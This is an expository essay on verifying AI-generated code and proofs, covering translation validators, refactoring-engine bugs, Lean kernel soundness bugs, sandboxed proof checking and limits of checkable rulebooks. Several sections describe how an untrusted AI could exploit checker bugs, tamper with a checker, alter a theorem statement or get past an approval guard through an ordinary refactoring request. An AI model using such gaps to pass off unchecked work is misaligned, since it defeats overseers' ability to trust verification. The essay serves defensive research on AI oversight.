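In the 1990s George Necula, working with Peter Lee at Carnegie Mellon University, developed *proof-carrying code* for people who want to run programs from suppliers they don't trust. The recipient first publishes a safety policy, such as "never read memory outside this region". The supplier then sends the program with a proof that it obeys the policy. The recipient's software works out from the program itself what must be proved, and checks that the proof establishes it.

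The proof is a *certificate*, evidence that the recipient can check by machine without trusting whoever produced it. If an attacker alters the program in transit, the old proof will usually no longer be valid for it, and if the proof is still valid, the altered program also obeys the policy. The supplier does the difficult work of finding the proof, while the recipient needs only a fairly small checker.

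*Translation validation*, which Amir Pnueli, Michael Siegel and Eli Singerman introduced in 1998, applies the idea to compilers. Proving that a compiler always works is a huge task, so a validator instead compares the code before and after each change. The check doesn't depend on how the compiler produced the new code, so that code could equally well come from a language model.

Alive2 is the best-known validator for LLVM, and LLVM's developers use it to vet new optimisations. It converts the old and new versions of a function into logical formulas. A solver, which is a program that searches for values satisfying a formula, then looks for an input on which the new version does something the old one didn't allow. If there is no such input, the new version refines the old. Researchers have built similar checkers for database queries.

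Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, describe three limits of Alive2. It checks numbers of one fixed size at a time, so a proof for 32-bit numbers doesn't cover 64-bit ones. It follows loops only up to a chosen number of repetitions. It also runs out of time on some simple-looking arithmetic. For example, dividing x by y, rounding down and multiplying by y never gives more than x. Alive2 failed to confirm this for 32-bit numbers in two hours, because its solver breaks the arithmetic down into operations on individual bits.

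#### A trained optimiser behind a checker

Singh, Feng and Saha (2026), in *Verified Learning for Compiler Optimization*, used Alive2 to check the output of a language model. The model rewrites functions so that the program calculates a value only when needed, which saves time if the value often goes unused. They trained the model on examples from Wyvern, an existing optimiser that uses hand-written rules, and did not use Alive2 during training. When a check failed, the system sent the error back to the model for another attempt.

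In a test on LLVM's own collection of programs, 19 failed at first, and the model repaired all of them within two to nine rounds. Seventeen had only syntax errors. Singh and colleagues observed no changes in behaviour among the accepted rewrites, although Alive2's limit on loops makes this weaker than a full proof.

The accepted programs' average running time was about twice that of Wyvern's versions, and only 9.8% were faster than Wyvern's. Singh and colleagues attribute the model's caution to the verification, but this seems doubtful, since the model never saw Alive2's verdicts during training and few programs failed the check. It seems more likely that the model had learned only part of Wyvern's skill. The checker could not make slow programs faster because all it could do was reject incorrect ones.

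### Trivet: a language model that writes the proofs

Liao and colleagues built a system called Trivet, in which a language model proves in Lean that a change to LLVM code is correct. Ordinary software writes the theorem that the new function refines the old one. It then divides the proof into cases, proves the routine ones and leaves gaps for the rest. The model, GPT-5.5, tries to fill the gaps, using Lean's error messages to correct its attempts.

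At the same time, Trivet prompts the model for a counterexample, an input on which the change goes wrong. Ordinary software turns each suggestion into a Lean proof that the new function doesn't refine the old one. Trivet stops when Lean accepts a proof either way.

A proof of correctness must meet four conditions. Lean's kernel must accept it. It must not contain `sorry` or `admit`, placeholders that let a user skip part of a proof. It may rely only on Lean's standard axioms. The theorem and the two functions must be unchanged, because a model that could edit the theorem could replace it with a trivial one. The model's instructions also forbid such edits, but the guarantee comes from checking for them.

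Liao and colleagues tested Trivet on 148 transformations, half of them valid. It proved all 74 valid ones correct and refuted 73 of the 74 invalid ones. The remaining one replaced a loop that adds x to a total n times with the multiplication x × n. The two versions differ only if n is zero and x is what LLVM calls a *poison* value, the result of an earlier invalid calculation. The loop then never uses x and returns 0, while the multiplication returns poison. The model failed to find this counterexample in five attempts, so Trivet gave no verdict.

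Thirty of the valid transformations had no loops and used numbers of a fixed size, which put them within Alive2's scope. Alive2 validated 20 of them and Trivet validated all 30. The comparison is weak evidence of how often Alive2 succeeds in ordinary use, because Liao and colleagues deliberately chose 15 cases that were easy for Alive2 and 15 that were hard. Alive2 proved each easy case in under a second, while Trivet typically took nearly eight minutes. Alive2 proved only five of the hard cases within two hours, while Trivet proved each of the 15 in 21 minutes or less.

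The model proved all 60 valid loop-free transformations with the prepared outline, but only 47 without it. On those 47, the average cost was $1.47 with the outline and $13.23 without it. Trivet covers only a small part of what compilers do. It handles operations on whole numbers and one simple form of loop, but not memory or numbers with fractional parts.

### Why the two methods converge

Every primitive step in a proof that Lean accepts follows one of the kernel's rules. The model may have guessed, made mistakes or tried to cheat before finding the proof, but this doesn't affect what the kernel accepts. A model that writes freely but whose output must pass a *sound* checker, one that never accepts a false claim, is therefore as restricted as a model that can only apply the rules one at a time.

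AlphaTensor shows this clearly. A model could write down any list of arrays without playing the game, and a checker that added them up and compared the total with T would accept exactly the lists that finish the game. The two methods are also close in proof assistants. Hurd (2011), in *necessity of the primitive inference rules*, describes software that logs the steps HOL Light takes so that a separate kernel can use them, which makes the same derivation both a series of permitted moves and a certificate.

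The argument needs more care when the permitted steps are changes to programs, not steps of logic. Starting from a program P, let S be the set of programs that a model can reach through behaviour-preserving operations. Let A be the set of programs for which a sound checker would accept some proof of equivalence to P, and let E be the set of all programs equivalent to P. If the checker's logic can justify every operation, then:

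**S ⊆ A ⊆ E**

Everything in all three sets behaves like P, so the guarantee is the same. But A can be much larger than S. Zhu proved that no sequence of fold and unfold steps can turn insertion sort into merge sort, a much faster method, even with new definitions of the permitted kind. The rules can reduce a program's recursion depth (the number of nested calls waiting to finish) only by a constant factor. Insertion sort needs a depth of about a million for a million items, while merge sort needs about 20, and the ratio grows with the length of the list. A checker can accept the replacement if it is given a proof that both methods sort correctly, however different the two programs look.

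An overseer who cares only about the proved property is better served by checking the finished result, which allows more improvements for the same guarantee. But allowing only valid steps limits which programs the model can reach, and this can give protection that nobody wrote into the theorem. For example, a checker that compares only outputs would accept a rewrite that adds a timing leak to a cryptographic function, but a model limited to renaming variables cannot introduce one. To get the same protection from a checker, the overseer would have to anticipate the leak and rule it out in the statement to prove.

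The argument also holds only if the model cannot run code that hasn't passed the check. It applies less directly to Alive2, where a positive result depends on a large solver having searched correctly, so there may be no list of steps for a small kernel to recheck.

### Who pays for the proof, and what happens without one

The builders of a tool that allows only valid steps prove once that each operation is correct whenever its preconditions hold, so each use requires only a test of those preconditions. Checking finished work requires someone to find a new proof for every change. This used to take too much work to be practical, since the proof often required ten times as much code as the program itself, according to Liao and colleagues. Language models have greatly reduced that work, but several minutes per proof would still be too slow for a compiler that makes thousands of small changes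 to each program.

Combining the two approaches avoids much of this work. Many of Trivet's theorems cover numbers of every permitted size, so they establish a general rule rather than a single change. Once Lean has accepted such a proof, developers could add the rule to a compiler's list of operations and use it without proving it again, as long as the compiler implements the rule that Lean checked. A model that writes freely could also extend the list by proposing a new optimisation and proving it.

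The two methods also fail differently. If an agent requests a rename that would cause a clash, the tool rejects it and leaves the program as it was after the last valid step. The agent usually learns which precondition failed. If an agent rewrites a whole module and no proof of equivalence is found, all of the work is in doubt, because the rewrite may be wrong or may be correct but hard to prove. A timeout in Alive2 doesn't distinguish these cases, which is one reason Trivet also looks for a counterexample.

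The guarantee holds only if an overseer rejects every change that lacks a proof, including some good ones. People under pressure to deliver may not do this. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) applied Lean to existing cryptographic software and stated six theorems about one function. An AI prover called Aleph completed two of the proofs. The other four were still marked `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, at the time of writing.

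Finally, readers can learn more from some steps than from others. "Rename `calc` to `total`" describes a change to the program, while "Apply MK_COMB to lines 2 and 3" describes a move in a logical argument. A reviewer could read 50,000 moves of the second kind and learn almost nothing about what the program now does. Harrison admits that even the shorter scripts people write to generate these moves can be hard to read. Aleph's proofs were more approachable, because it divided the work into small reusable results and added a summary of its plan. But to learn what changed, and not only that the change was safe, a reviewer still has to compare the old and new programs.

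### How far checking reaches when the statement is precise

Mathematics suits this method because a short statement can specify exactly what a proof must show. A reader who trusts Lean has to understand the statement and its definitions but can leave checking the proof to Lean's kernel, so it hardly matters whether the AI system that wrote the proof was honest. Klaus and colleagues cite a reported score of 99.4% for Aleph on PutnamBench, a collection of problems from a university mathematics competition. By late 2026, AI systems had also produced Lean-checked proofs of research problems that had been open for decades.

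Software seldom comes with such a statement. In the work by Klaus and colleagues, people still had to write the specifications, choose the mathematical concepts to express them in, and find the *loop invariants*, facts that stay true each time a loop repeats. Trivet's model later supplied the invariants for its one simple form of loop. Some of the production code was too complicated for the translation tools, so Klaus and colleagues rewrote its mathematical core in a simpler form and verified that instead. They consider the two versions equivalent, but Lean checked only the simpler one.

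## What the overseer still has to trust

The guarantees described so far don't depend on the AI, but they do depend on the software that does the checking and on several assumptions about that software. Together these make up the *trusted base*, which is everything that must be right for the guarantee to hold. For the rename in the billing program, it has five parts:

1. The code that performs the operation. It must change every reference to `calc` and nothing else.
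2. The preconditions. They must stop the rename whenever it would do harm.
3. The model of the language, meaning the rules the tool uses to work out what a program does. If its rules for matching names to functions are wrong, it will edit the wrong call.
4. The specification. "Behaves as before" must cover the effects that the overseer cares about.
5. The machine underneath, including the compiler, the operating system, the processor and the *runtime*, the supporting software that manages memory while a program runs.

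A fault in any of these five parts can break the guarantee, even if the other four are perfect. The arrangement helps only if the parts are more reliable than the AI, or at least easier to inspect and repair.

### Bugs in refactoring tools

In *An Empirical Study of Refactoring Engine Bugs* (2024), Wang, Xu and colleagues examined bugs that developers had already fixed in three Java programming tools, Eclipse, IntelliJ IDEA and NetBeans. They searched the projects' records for reports that mentioned refactoring and collected 1,651, with fixes dating from 2005 to 2024. Two of the researchers read them all and kept 518 distinct bugs whose reports included a program that triggered the fault. In 242 cases the refactored program didn't compile, and in 106 the tool crashed.

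Programmers notice those failures quickly. The 66 cases in which the program still compiled but behaved differently are more serious for an overseer. One program printed "Counter: 15" before an Eclipse refactoring and "Counter: 5" afterwards, because Eclipse had redirected a call from one object to another without warning.

Wang and colleagues could also identify the cause of 326 of the bugs by reading the developers' fixes. The causes match the first three parts of the trusted base fairly well. The code that rewrites the program was at fault in 165 cases and the preconditions in 62. In another 86, the tool had analysed the program incorrectly, for example by assigning the wrong type to an expression. Many bugs involved complicated language features. Preconditions often needed revision because the language had gained new features, so a tool that is correct for one version of Java may be wrong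 for the next.

Wang and colleagues then used the old reports to look for similar faults in the latest versions of the tools, and found 130 new bugs. They submitted 21 of these to the developers, who confirmed ten and fixed seven.

These bug reports don't give a failure rate, because nobody counted the refactorings that went well. Among the reported bugs that caused either a compilation error or a change of behaviour, only about a fifth changed behaviour. That probably understates the share of silent errors, since users report what they notice. Soares, Gheyi and Massoni (2013), in *Automated Behavioral Testing of Refactoring Engines*, looked for both kinds systematically by generating large numbers of small Java programs, refactoring them automatically, and running tests to compare each program before and after. In 153,444 transformations they found 57 bugs that caused compilation errors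 and 63 that changed behaviour, so the silent kind made up slightly more than half.

#### An array access that loses its guard

In *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection*, Gheyi, Melo and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 226 refactoring bugs as pairs of complete programs, one original and one refactored. They confirmed each bug by running software, but they started from Wang and colleagues' collection, so theirs is not independent evidence of how common the bugs are. In 185 pairs, the refactored program fails to compile. In the other 41, it compiles but fails a test that the original passes. The original programs average 11 lines, so small, ordinary programs can trigger these bugs.

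One of the 41 involves *Extract Method*, a refactoring that moves a piece of code into a new method and leaves a call in its place. The original code, slightly abbreviated, is:

```
Object[] x = {};       // an array with nothing in it
boolean c = false;
if (c) print(x[0]);
else   print("ok");
```

With one of its options switched on, IntelliJ IDEA turned the last two lines into this:

```
g(c, x[0]);

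void g(boolean c, Object y) {
    if (c) print(y);
    else   print("ok");
}
```

In the original, c is false, so the program skips `x[0]` and prints "ok". In the new version, `x[0]` is an argument of the call to `g`, and Java evaluates every argument before it enters a method, so the program tries to read the first item of an empty array and stops with an error before it tests c. The tool could have avoided this by passing the whole array and reading `x[0]` inside `g`.

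The new code type-checks and looks reasonable. According to Gheyi and colleagues, even experienced IntelliJ developers didn't understand the problem from the first bug report. In the billing program, the guarded expression might be a payment, as in `if (approved) log(pay(invoice))`. A tool that made the same mistake there would pay the invoice before checking for approval. An AI system could then get round the approval step just by requesting an ordinary refactoring.

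### Preconditions that are too weak or too strong

The guarantee requires the tool to permit only requests that the operation can carry out without breaking the promised property. It fails if the preconditions are too weak, because the tool then permits some requests that break the property. Preconditions that are too strong make the tool refuse some requests that would have preserved it. A tool can have both faults at once, on different requests.

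A refactoring tool can break a program if it lacks a necessary precondition. When a Python program compares two objects with `<`, Python calls a method named `__lt__`. In *Bugs in the Shadows*, Oliveira, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) asked the refactoring library Rope to rename that method to `compare`. Rope changed the name wherever it appeared, but `<` doesn't contain the name, so the next comparison stopped the program with an error. Rope needed a precondition that blocks the renaming of such methods.

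Oliveira and colleagues found 29 bugs in 1,152 attempted refactorings of one Python project. In 317 attempts, they asked for a new name that Python reserves for its own use. The refactoring library Rope failed to apply one of these requests and produced faulty code for the other 316. Few programmers would choose such a name, so a missing precondition of this kind can go years without doing much harm. But an AI system may send requests that no programmer would think of, either by accident or because it is looking for a gap in the preconditions.

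Preconditions that are too strong block useful work, though they don't threaten the guarantee. Eclipse, for example, once flagged a valid change because it "could not resolve type int", although `int` is one of Java's basic types. If an agent can also edit files directly, it may respond to a wrong refusal by making the change itself, without any guarantee.

As with calls made through reflection, no algorithm can tell for every program whether reading `x[0]` early is safe, so a tool must either permit some harmful requests or refuse some harmless ones. Programmers who test their own work may prefer a permissive tool, but an overseer who doesn't trust the system making the requests should prefer a strict one.

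### False proofs that Lean accepted

In 2026, people using AI systems found a series of ways to make the proof assistant Lean accept false proofs, even though proof assistants should be much more reliable than refactoring tools. Only the kernel decides which proofs count, and its developers know that every accepted proof depends on the kernel being correct.

The best-known case concerns the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly apply one rule: halve the number if it is even, and otherwise triple it and add one. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof", written with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry` placeholders, and Lean accepted it.

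In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, traces the error to the kernel's handling of an unusual kind of data type. The kernel left one part of the definition unchecked, so a malformed definition could get through and lead to a contradiction. The same method could have "proved" anything, so the disproof contained no information about the Collatz conjecture.

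On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's work to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. Lean's developers posted a fix an hour later and released a corrected version the same day. De Moura describes the bug as a programming mistake rather than a flaw in Lean's underlying logic.

The front end of Lean, which processes what users type, would have caught the malformed definition, but programs can also send definitions straight to the kernel. De Moura rejected suggestions to close that route because an attacker could also write Lean's stored files directly or alter its memory, so the kernel has to detect bad definitions on its own. Refactoring tools likewise need to check preconditions in the command that makes the change. If only the editor's rename menu rejects bad names, an agent that calls the command directly bypasses the check.

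Patrick Hulin had found another bug a few days earlier with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). OpenAI's Daniel Selsam then searched the kernel with the company's internal models and found more. The September release notes, *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), describe three further routes to a contradiction from that search, two in the kernel and one in the runtime. All three require deliberately constructed input, so someone writing an honest proof would be very unlikely to encounter them. The same release dropped support for older versions of an outside arithmetic library because bugs in them could also make Lean produce false results.

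Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a different kind of flaw, found in Lean's standard library. A function for cutting up text had both a logical definition for use in proofs and compiled code for speed, and the two gave different answers for certain extreme inputs. A user could combine those answers to derive a contradiction and then "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, with Lean's editor displaying its usual marks of success.

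The false proof worked only because Lean lets users settle some steps by running compiled code, which means trusting the compiler and parts of the library as well as the kernel. The kernel itself was not at fault. Lean records the use of compiled code as an extra axiom, so anyone who listed the proof's axioms would have seen it. Trivet's rule that a proof may use only the standard axioms would have excluded this proof. Lean's developers merged a fix for the related memory problem about three hours after the report, and made the two versions agree within five days.

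### Small kernels and several kernels

Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, blames the Collatz bug on the amount of work done by Lean's kernel, which has built-in rules for complicated data types. Paulson created Isabelle, a proof assistant in the LCF tradition. Like HOL Light, it constructs those types from a few basic principles, using code outside the kernel, so a mistake in the construction cannot create a false theorem. Paulson admits that this is tedious to program and that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, though he considers its record better than that of some other systems.

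A second defence is to check each proof with several kernels written by different people. Paulson doubted that this helped. On 30 July he wrote that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had missed, and pointed out that nanoda, a separate kernel for Lean, had also accepted the Collatz disproof.

Two days later, de Moura's postmortem was more encouraging. Kumar's proof had passed an older version of nanoda because of an unrelated bug, which nanoda's developers had already fixed. Nanoda also caught all the further bugs that Selsam had found by then. That answers part of Paulson's objection, although researchers were looking for these bugs, and no one had believed a false theorem because of them. Nanoda did accept one of the false proofs from September.

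How much a second kernel helps depends on where the proofs come from. Someone making honest mistakes is very unlikely to produce a false proof that both kernels accept. For someone searching for such a proof, the main question is whether one can feasibly be found. The Collatz disproof shows that one proof can exploit two unrelated bugs. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Kernels that share a design are even easier to defeat together. A third kernel, lean4lean, had copied the official kernel's treatment of these data types and had the same bug.

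Lean's developers responded by adding four more kernels and a command that runs them all, as de Moura reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026). Anthropic's Claude wrote one of these, con-leche, and proved it consistent under close supervision by Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers. The proof shows that con-leche can never accept a contradiction if the set theory behind the proof is consistent. It doesn't cover the compiler or runtime, so another kernel, con-ron, performs the same checks in a different programming language.

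This is partly circular, because the official kernel checked the proof about con-leche. But con-leche could be unsound only if its code contained an error and the official kernel had accepted an invalid proof that it didn't. The extra checking also takes little time for ordinary projects, since con-leche can check Lean's entire main library of mathematics in about 100 seconds. De Moura adds that the current method doesn't scale to the largest AI-written proofs, such as Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which has more than 13 million lines.

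### Keeping the checker out of the AI's reach

Even a perfect kernel gives no protection if the AI can tamper with it. Lean files can contain programs that run while Lean is processing the file, and such a program could interfere with the checker or change what a theorem appears to state. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* therefore places unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious ones, and recommends a tool called Comparator for them. It works as follows:

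1. The overseer writes a "challenge" file that states the theorem, with `sorry` in place of the proof.
2. The AI supplies a "solution" file with the same theorem and a proof.
3. Comparator processes the solution inside a *sandbox*, a restricted environment that limits what a program can touch, and exports the result as plain data.
4. Outside the sandbox, it confirms that the theorem and every definition it depends on match the challenge, and that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
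5. It passes the exported proof to one or more kernels.

The August release notes, *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), show how much the separation helps. Of the five definite soundness bugs they list, three could not affect people who used Comparator. The other two, including the Collatz bug, survived the export and could mislead anyone who relied on the official kernel alone.

An overseer who uses Comparator with every kernel still has to trust Lean's logic, the sandbox and Comparator's own code, and to assume that no bug or combination of bugs causes every kernel to accept the same invalid proof. Reservoir's *Comparator* also lists the operating system and the hardware as things to trust. The overseer also has to write the right theorem in the challenge file, because no kernel can check that it is the intended one.

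### Wrong statements and unproved code

*The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) demonstrates the last problem with the Goldbach conjecture, which states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Subtraction of whole numbers in Lean normally stops at zero, so 6 − 20 gives 0. The paper uses this kind of subtraction in place of an exact equation, so 3 and 3 count as a suitable pair of primes for 20, and for every other even number from 6 upwards. The altered statement is easy to prove, and all six kernel checks correctly accepted the proof, since it does establish the statement in the file.

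Goldbach takes one line to state, so a careful reader could notice the change. Other statements depend on long definitions. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) discusses an AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem in algebra. Its essential definitions take up about 5,600 lines, and the blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them carefully. The same post examines the 290 results that OpenAI published with Lean code in October 2026. For about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came "with Lean code" could easily assume so.

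In software, the commonest gap is code that no theorem mentions. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a library for compressing and decompressing files, and proved parts of it correct in Lean. One of their main theorems covers any data smaller than a gigabyte:

**decompress(compress(data)) = data**

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break the library. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation, so that the attacker would not know which code had proofs, and set a Claude agent to work. The agent ran the library more than 105 million times on generated inputs, many of them malformed, over about 19 hours. It found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, which is an impressive result for a compression library.

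Claude found that a 156-byte file could crash lean-zip. Before lean-zip decompresses a file, its archive parser reads the header to learn how large the contents are. The parser used this size without checking it, so if the header listed more data than any computer can hold, the program would run out of memory trying to make room for it. The agents had proved no theorems about the parser. The round-trip theorem wouldn't have helped either, because it covers only files produced by lean-zip's own `compress` function, and an attacker can write a file by hand. Claude also found a memory error in Lean's runtime, which all Lean programs rely on and which the proofs assume is correct.

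Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026) reports five vulnerabilities in CE Labs' cryptographic libraries. CE Labs replied that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. Even if that is true, customers run the whole library, and an attacker can target the unverified parts. An overseer therefore needs to know which parts of a system the proofs cover, as well as whether they are valid.

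### Why rare bugs matter more with a strong optimiser

Suppose a refactoring tool goes wrong on one possible request in a million. Ten programmers who each make 20 typical requests a day would run into the bug about once in 5,000 working days, or roughly 20 years, so they could sensibly ignore it. A model that tries 100 requests a second on its own copy of the tool gets through a million in less than three hours. Once the model has found the bug, it can exploit it at any time.

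A system can choose an invalid output that its checker missed even if the model isn't hostile. For example, a system might generate 10,000 rewrites of a slow function, discard those that fail a check, and keep the fastest of the rest. Valid rewrites might save at most 10% of the running time. If an invalid rewrite skips half of the work and a bug in the checker lets it through, it will be the fastest, so the system will choose it. Generating more candidates makes this more likely. A checker with a very low error rate across all candidates can therefore have a high error rate among the ones people use.

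Even so, a bug in a shared checker is easier to deal with than bugs scattered through generated code, because there is only one place to look and one repair protects everyone who installs it. The AI systems that can exploit such bugs can also help find them first, and most of the Lean bugs described above were found through deliberate searches. After a repair, users can run their old proofs through the corrected kernel to see which ones fail, without anyone rereading 13 million lines. This works only if users install the repair, as the outdated copy of nanoda shows.

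The argument is weaker for refactoring tools, because there is much more to repair. Wang and colleagues' collection includes bugs in 99 kinds of refactoring, and the automated testing methods they reviewed covered only 30 of these. But an overseer can limit an AI to a short list of well-tested operations, which has a smaller trusted base, and a translation validator can catch many errors in the code that performs them.

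A language model can serve as a further check. When Gheyi and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 their 226 faulty refactorings, it classified 93.8% correctly. All the cases were bugs, so the figure doesn't measure how often the model would reject a correct change, and its training data may have included some of the public bug reports. But if the model can only reject changes, and never approve one that the other checks have rejected, its mistakes can't weaken the guarantee.

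Fixing a refactoring tool also doesn't repair the programs it has already damaged. If an earlier version of IntelliJ IDEA removed a guard, a corrected version won't restore it. To find such damage, a team needs the original program and a complete list of the operations applied to it, so that it can replay them with the corrected tool and compare the results.

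## What a fixed set of operations cannot do

The sixth premise of the argument is that an AI system confined to a fixed set of operations can do enough useful work. Even if every part of the trusted base works perfectly, the system may be unable to do the job its owners want. Some of its limits can be proved mathematically, without experiments. The simplest limit comes up every day, while some of the deeper ones mostly affect programs that few people would want to write.

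### Bug fixes and new features

Suppose the billing program charges every customer a cent too much. A corrected version would charge different amounts, so it wouldn't be equivalent to the original. Behaviour-preserving operations can only produce programs equivalent to the original, however many the AI uses, so even a helpful model cannot fix the bug with them. This follows from the same proof that a hostile model cannot combine safe steps into a harmful change.

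If a program can't print invoices in French, renaming and reorganising its code won't add that feature. An AI limited to operations like these can tidy code or make it faster, but many requests to programmers are for different behaviour.

Operations that refine a program allow slightly more freedom, because they can settle choices the original left open, such as the order of invoices from the same day. They can also create a new program from a specification, but somebody has to write the specification first.

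An overseer could also add operations that change behaviour in a limited way. For example, "set the tax rate to a number between 0% and 30%" would let an AI correct a wrong rate but not send data anywhere. This guarantee is weaker, since the AI could still choose the wrong rate. Each new kind of change would also need its own operation, and one as broad as "replace the body of this function with any code" would allow free-form generation again.

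### Equivalent programs that no rule connects

In a language that can express any computation, no finite list of behaviour-preserving operations lets an AI reach every program equivalent to the original. For example, Zhu showed that folding and unfolding, a well-known set of rules, cannot turn insertion sort into merge sort. Someone could add a rule for that case, but some equivalent programs would still be out of reach.

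The argument assumes that every rule preserves behaviour and that a machine can test whether a rule applies. Without the second condition, the single rule "replace this program with any equivalent one" would be enough. The argument then goes as follows:

1. A machine can check any proposed sequence of rewrites. It confirms that the first rule's pattern matches the program, makes the replacement, and moves on to the next rule. *Self-Supervised Learning to Prove Equivalence Between Straight-Line Programs via Rewrite Rules* (2021) uses this procedure for programs without loops and notes that it is cheap.
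2. A machine can therefore list every pair of programs that the rules connect. It tries all short programs with all short sequences of rewrites, then slightly longer ones, and so on. Every connected pair eventually appears on the list.
3. Suppose that the rules connected all equivalent programs. The list would then contain every equivalent pair and no others.
4. Take any computation M and write two small programs:

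```
watch(n):  run M for n steps; return 1 if it has stopped, otherwise 0
zero(n):   return 0
```

5. If M never stops, `watch` and `zero` both return 0 for every n, so they are equivalent. If M stops after 1,000 steps, they give different answers from n = 1,000 onwards.
6. Now run M and the listing machine side by side. Either M stops, or the pair `watch` and `zero` appears on the list. One of these must happen, so we would always find out whether M stops.
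7. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no machine can find this out for every M. The rules therefore cannot connect all equivalent programs.

The number of missing pairs must be infinite, because otherwise someone could complete the list of rules by adding them. Developers who keep adding verified rules will let the AI make more transformations, but they will never cover every equivalent pair. The same argument applies to proof checkers such as Lean. A checker accepts many equivalences that a short list of rules misses, but with any fixed set of axioms it still misses infinitely many others. *Non-Obfuscated Unprovable Programs & Many Resultant Subtleties* (2016) gives an extreme case, an artificial programming system in which a chosen formal theory cannot prove any two different programs equivalent.

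A more capable AI would be better at choosing which rules to apply, but it couldn't reach a program that no sequence of rules produces. Trying every sequence can also go on forever. One method, *equality saturation*, applies every rule wherever it fits and stores all the resulting versions of the program compactly. *Semantic foundations of equality saturation* (2025) proves that no algorithm can always tell whether this process will stop, even with a finite set of rules.

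### A theorem about checkable rulebooks

In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) considers an AI that writes programs freely and a gatekeeper that decides whether each one may run. The gatekeeper has two finite rulebooks, one for programs it permits and one for programs it forbids. A rulebook is *checkable* if every program it covers has a finite certificate that a machine can verify. Lean could serve as a checkable rulebook, and so could a list of operations, with the log of operations as the certificate.

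Pérez-Acle proves that the two rulebooks cannot both be complete and correct for any of three simple rules. For each rule, the table shows whether a checkable rulebook could cover all violations and whether one could cover all compliant programs.

| Rule | All violations? | All compliant programs? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Publish the same output whichever of two values a secret has | No | No |
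| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

Watching a program perform a forbidden action proves a violation, but a program that has behaved well for a million steps may still misbehave on the next one. A program could also run any computation M and perform the forbidden action only if M halts, so a rulebook that covered every safe program would again solve the halting problem.

Confidentiality is harder because silence can reveal a secret. Suppose a program publishes a number when the secret is 0 and has so far published nothing when the secret is 1. It may be leaking the secret, or the second run may just be slow. The last rule is difficult for a similar reason, since a program that hasn't answered yet may still do so, and one that has answered every request so far may fail to answer the next.

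Pérez-Acle acknowledges that most of the ingredients of these proofs are decades old. One of the newer results describes a safe program that a given rulebook cannot certify if the rulebook is *sound*, meaning that it never certifies an unsafe program. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety under the rulebook and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. A sound rulebook cannot certify this program, because the certificate would make it unsafe. The search therefore never succeeds, and the program never does anything forbidden.

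This program is the rulebook's checker plus a fixed amount of extra code. A sound rulebook whose checker is n bits long therefore omits a safe program of about n bits. Pérez-Acle built such programs for four simple checkers of 64 to 409 characters, and each needed less than 950 characters of extra code.

Time limits make the questions answerable, but answering them can still take a lot of computation. If the system stops every program after T steps, a gatekeeper can run the program for T steps in a sandbox and see what it does. Any checker that is much faster on every program must sometimes make a mistake or decline to answer, because a program can run the checker on itself and do the opposite of what it predicts. The program performs the forbidden action if the verdict is "permitted" and does nothing if it is "forbidden". If the verdict comes well before step T, the program has time to do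 this, and the verdict is wrong.

### What a gatekeeper can still guarantee

An overseer seldom needs a verdict on every possible program. Some programs must get through because people need them, while many other safe programs are optional. Pérez-Acle shows that a gatekeeper can meet all its obligations if it has a set of accepted programs such that:

**Required ⊆ Accepted ⊆ Safe**

The set of programs a gatekeeper accepts must include every program it is required to admit and none it is required to refuse. A gatekeeper that always reaches a decision exists if and only if a machine can decide, for some such set, whether any given program belongs to it. If the gatekeeper is allowed to never reach a decision on some programs, the machine only needs to eventually confirm each program that belongs to the set, and only those programs.

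For example, suppose the required programs have just two instructions, one to load a number and one to return it. There are infinitely many of these programs, one for each number, but a checker can recognise any of them by reading two lines. They all satisfy the three rules. The gatekeeper can therefore do everything required of it, even though no pair of rulebooks classifies all programs correctly.

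A fixed set of operations works in much the same way. The overseer decides which changes the AI needs to make and provides operations for them. The theorem is an obstacle only if the overseer insists on admitting every safe program, or some other set that no checkable list can separate from the unsafe ones. The practical difficulty is finding a list that is easy to check and still covers enough useful work.

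Very simple lists can exclude many compliant machines. Pérez-Acle examined every version of a small machine with three, four or five states. A list that accepted only machines with no forbidden action anywhere admitted 71.9% of the safe three-state machines but only 47.3% of the safe five-state ones. For confidentiality, a list of machines that publish nothing admitted 35.3% of the compliant three-state machines and 10.9% of the compliant five-state ones. Machines this small can be checked exactly, so these exclusions happened because the lists were crude, not because of the theorem.

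Pérez-Acle also tested 2.2 million random programs with between 4 and 24 instructions and found that about 1.6% were unsafe. Among the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, a test that watched the first 8 steps missed 30.2%, while a test of 32 steps missed 0.2%. Tests of 128 steps or more missed no unsafe programs of any length. Longer tests still wrongly rejected up to 0.37% of the compliant programs for breaching confidentiality, because those programs published the same endless output at different speeds depending on the secret.

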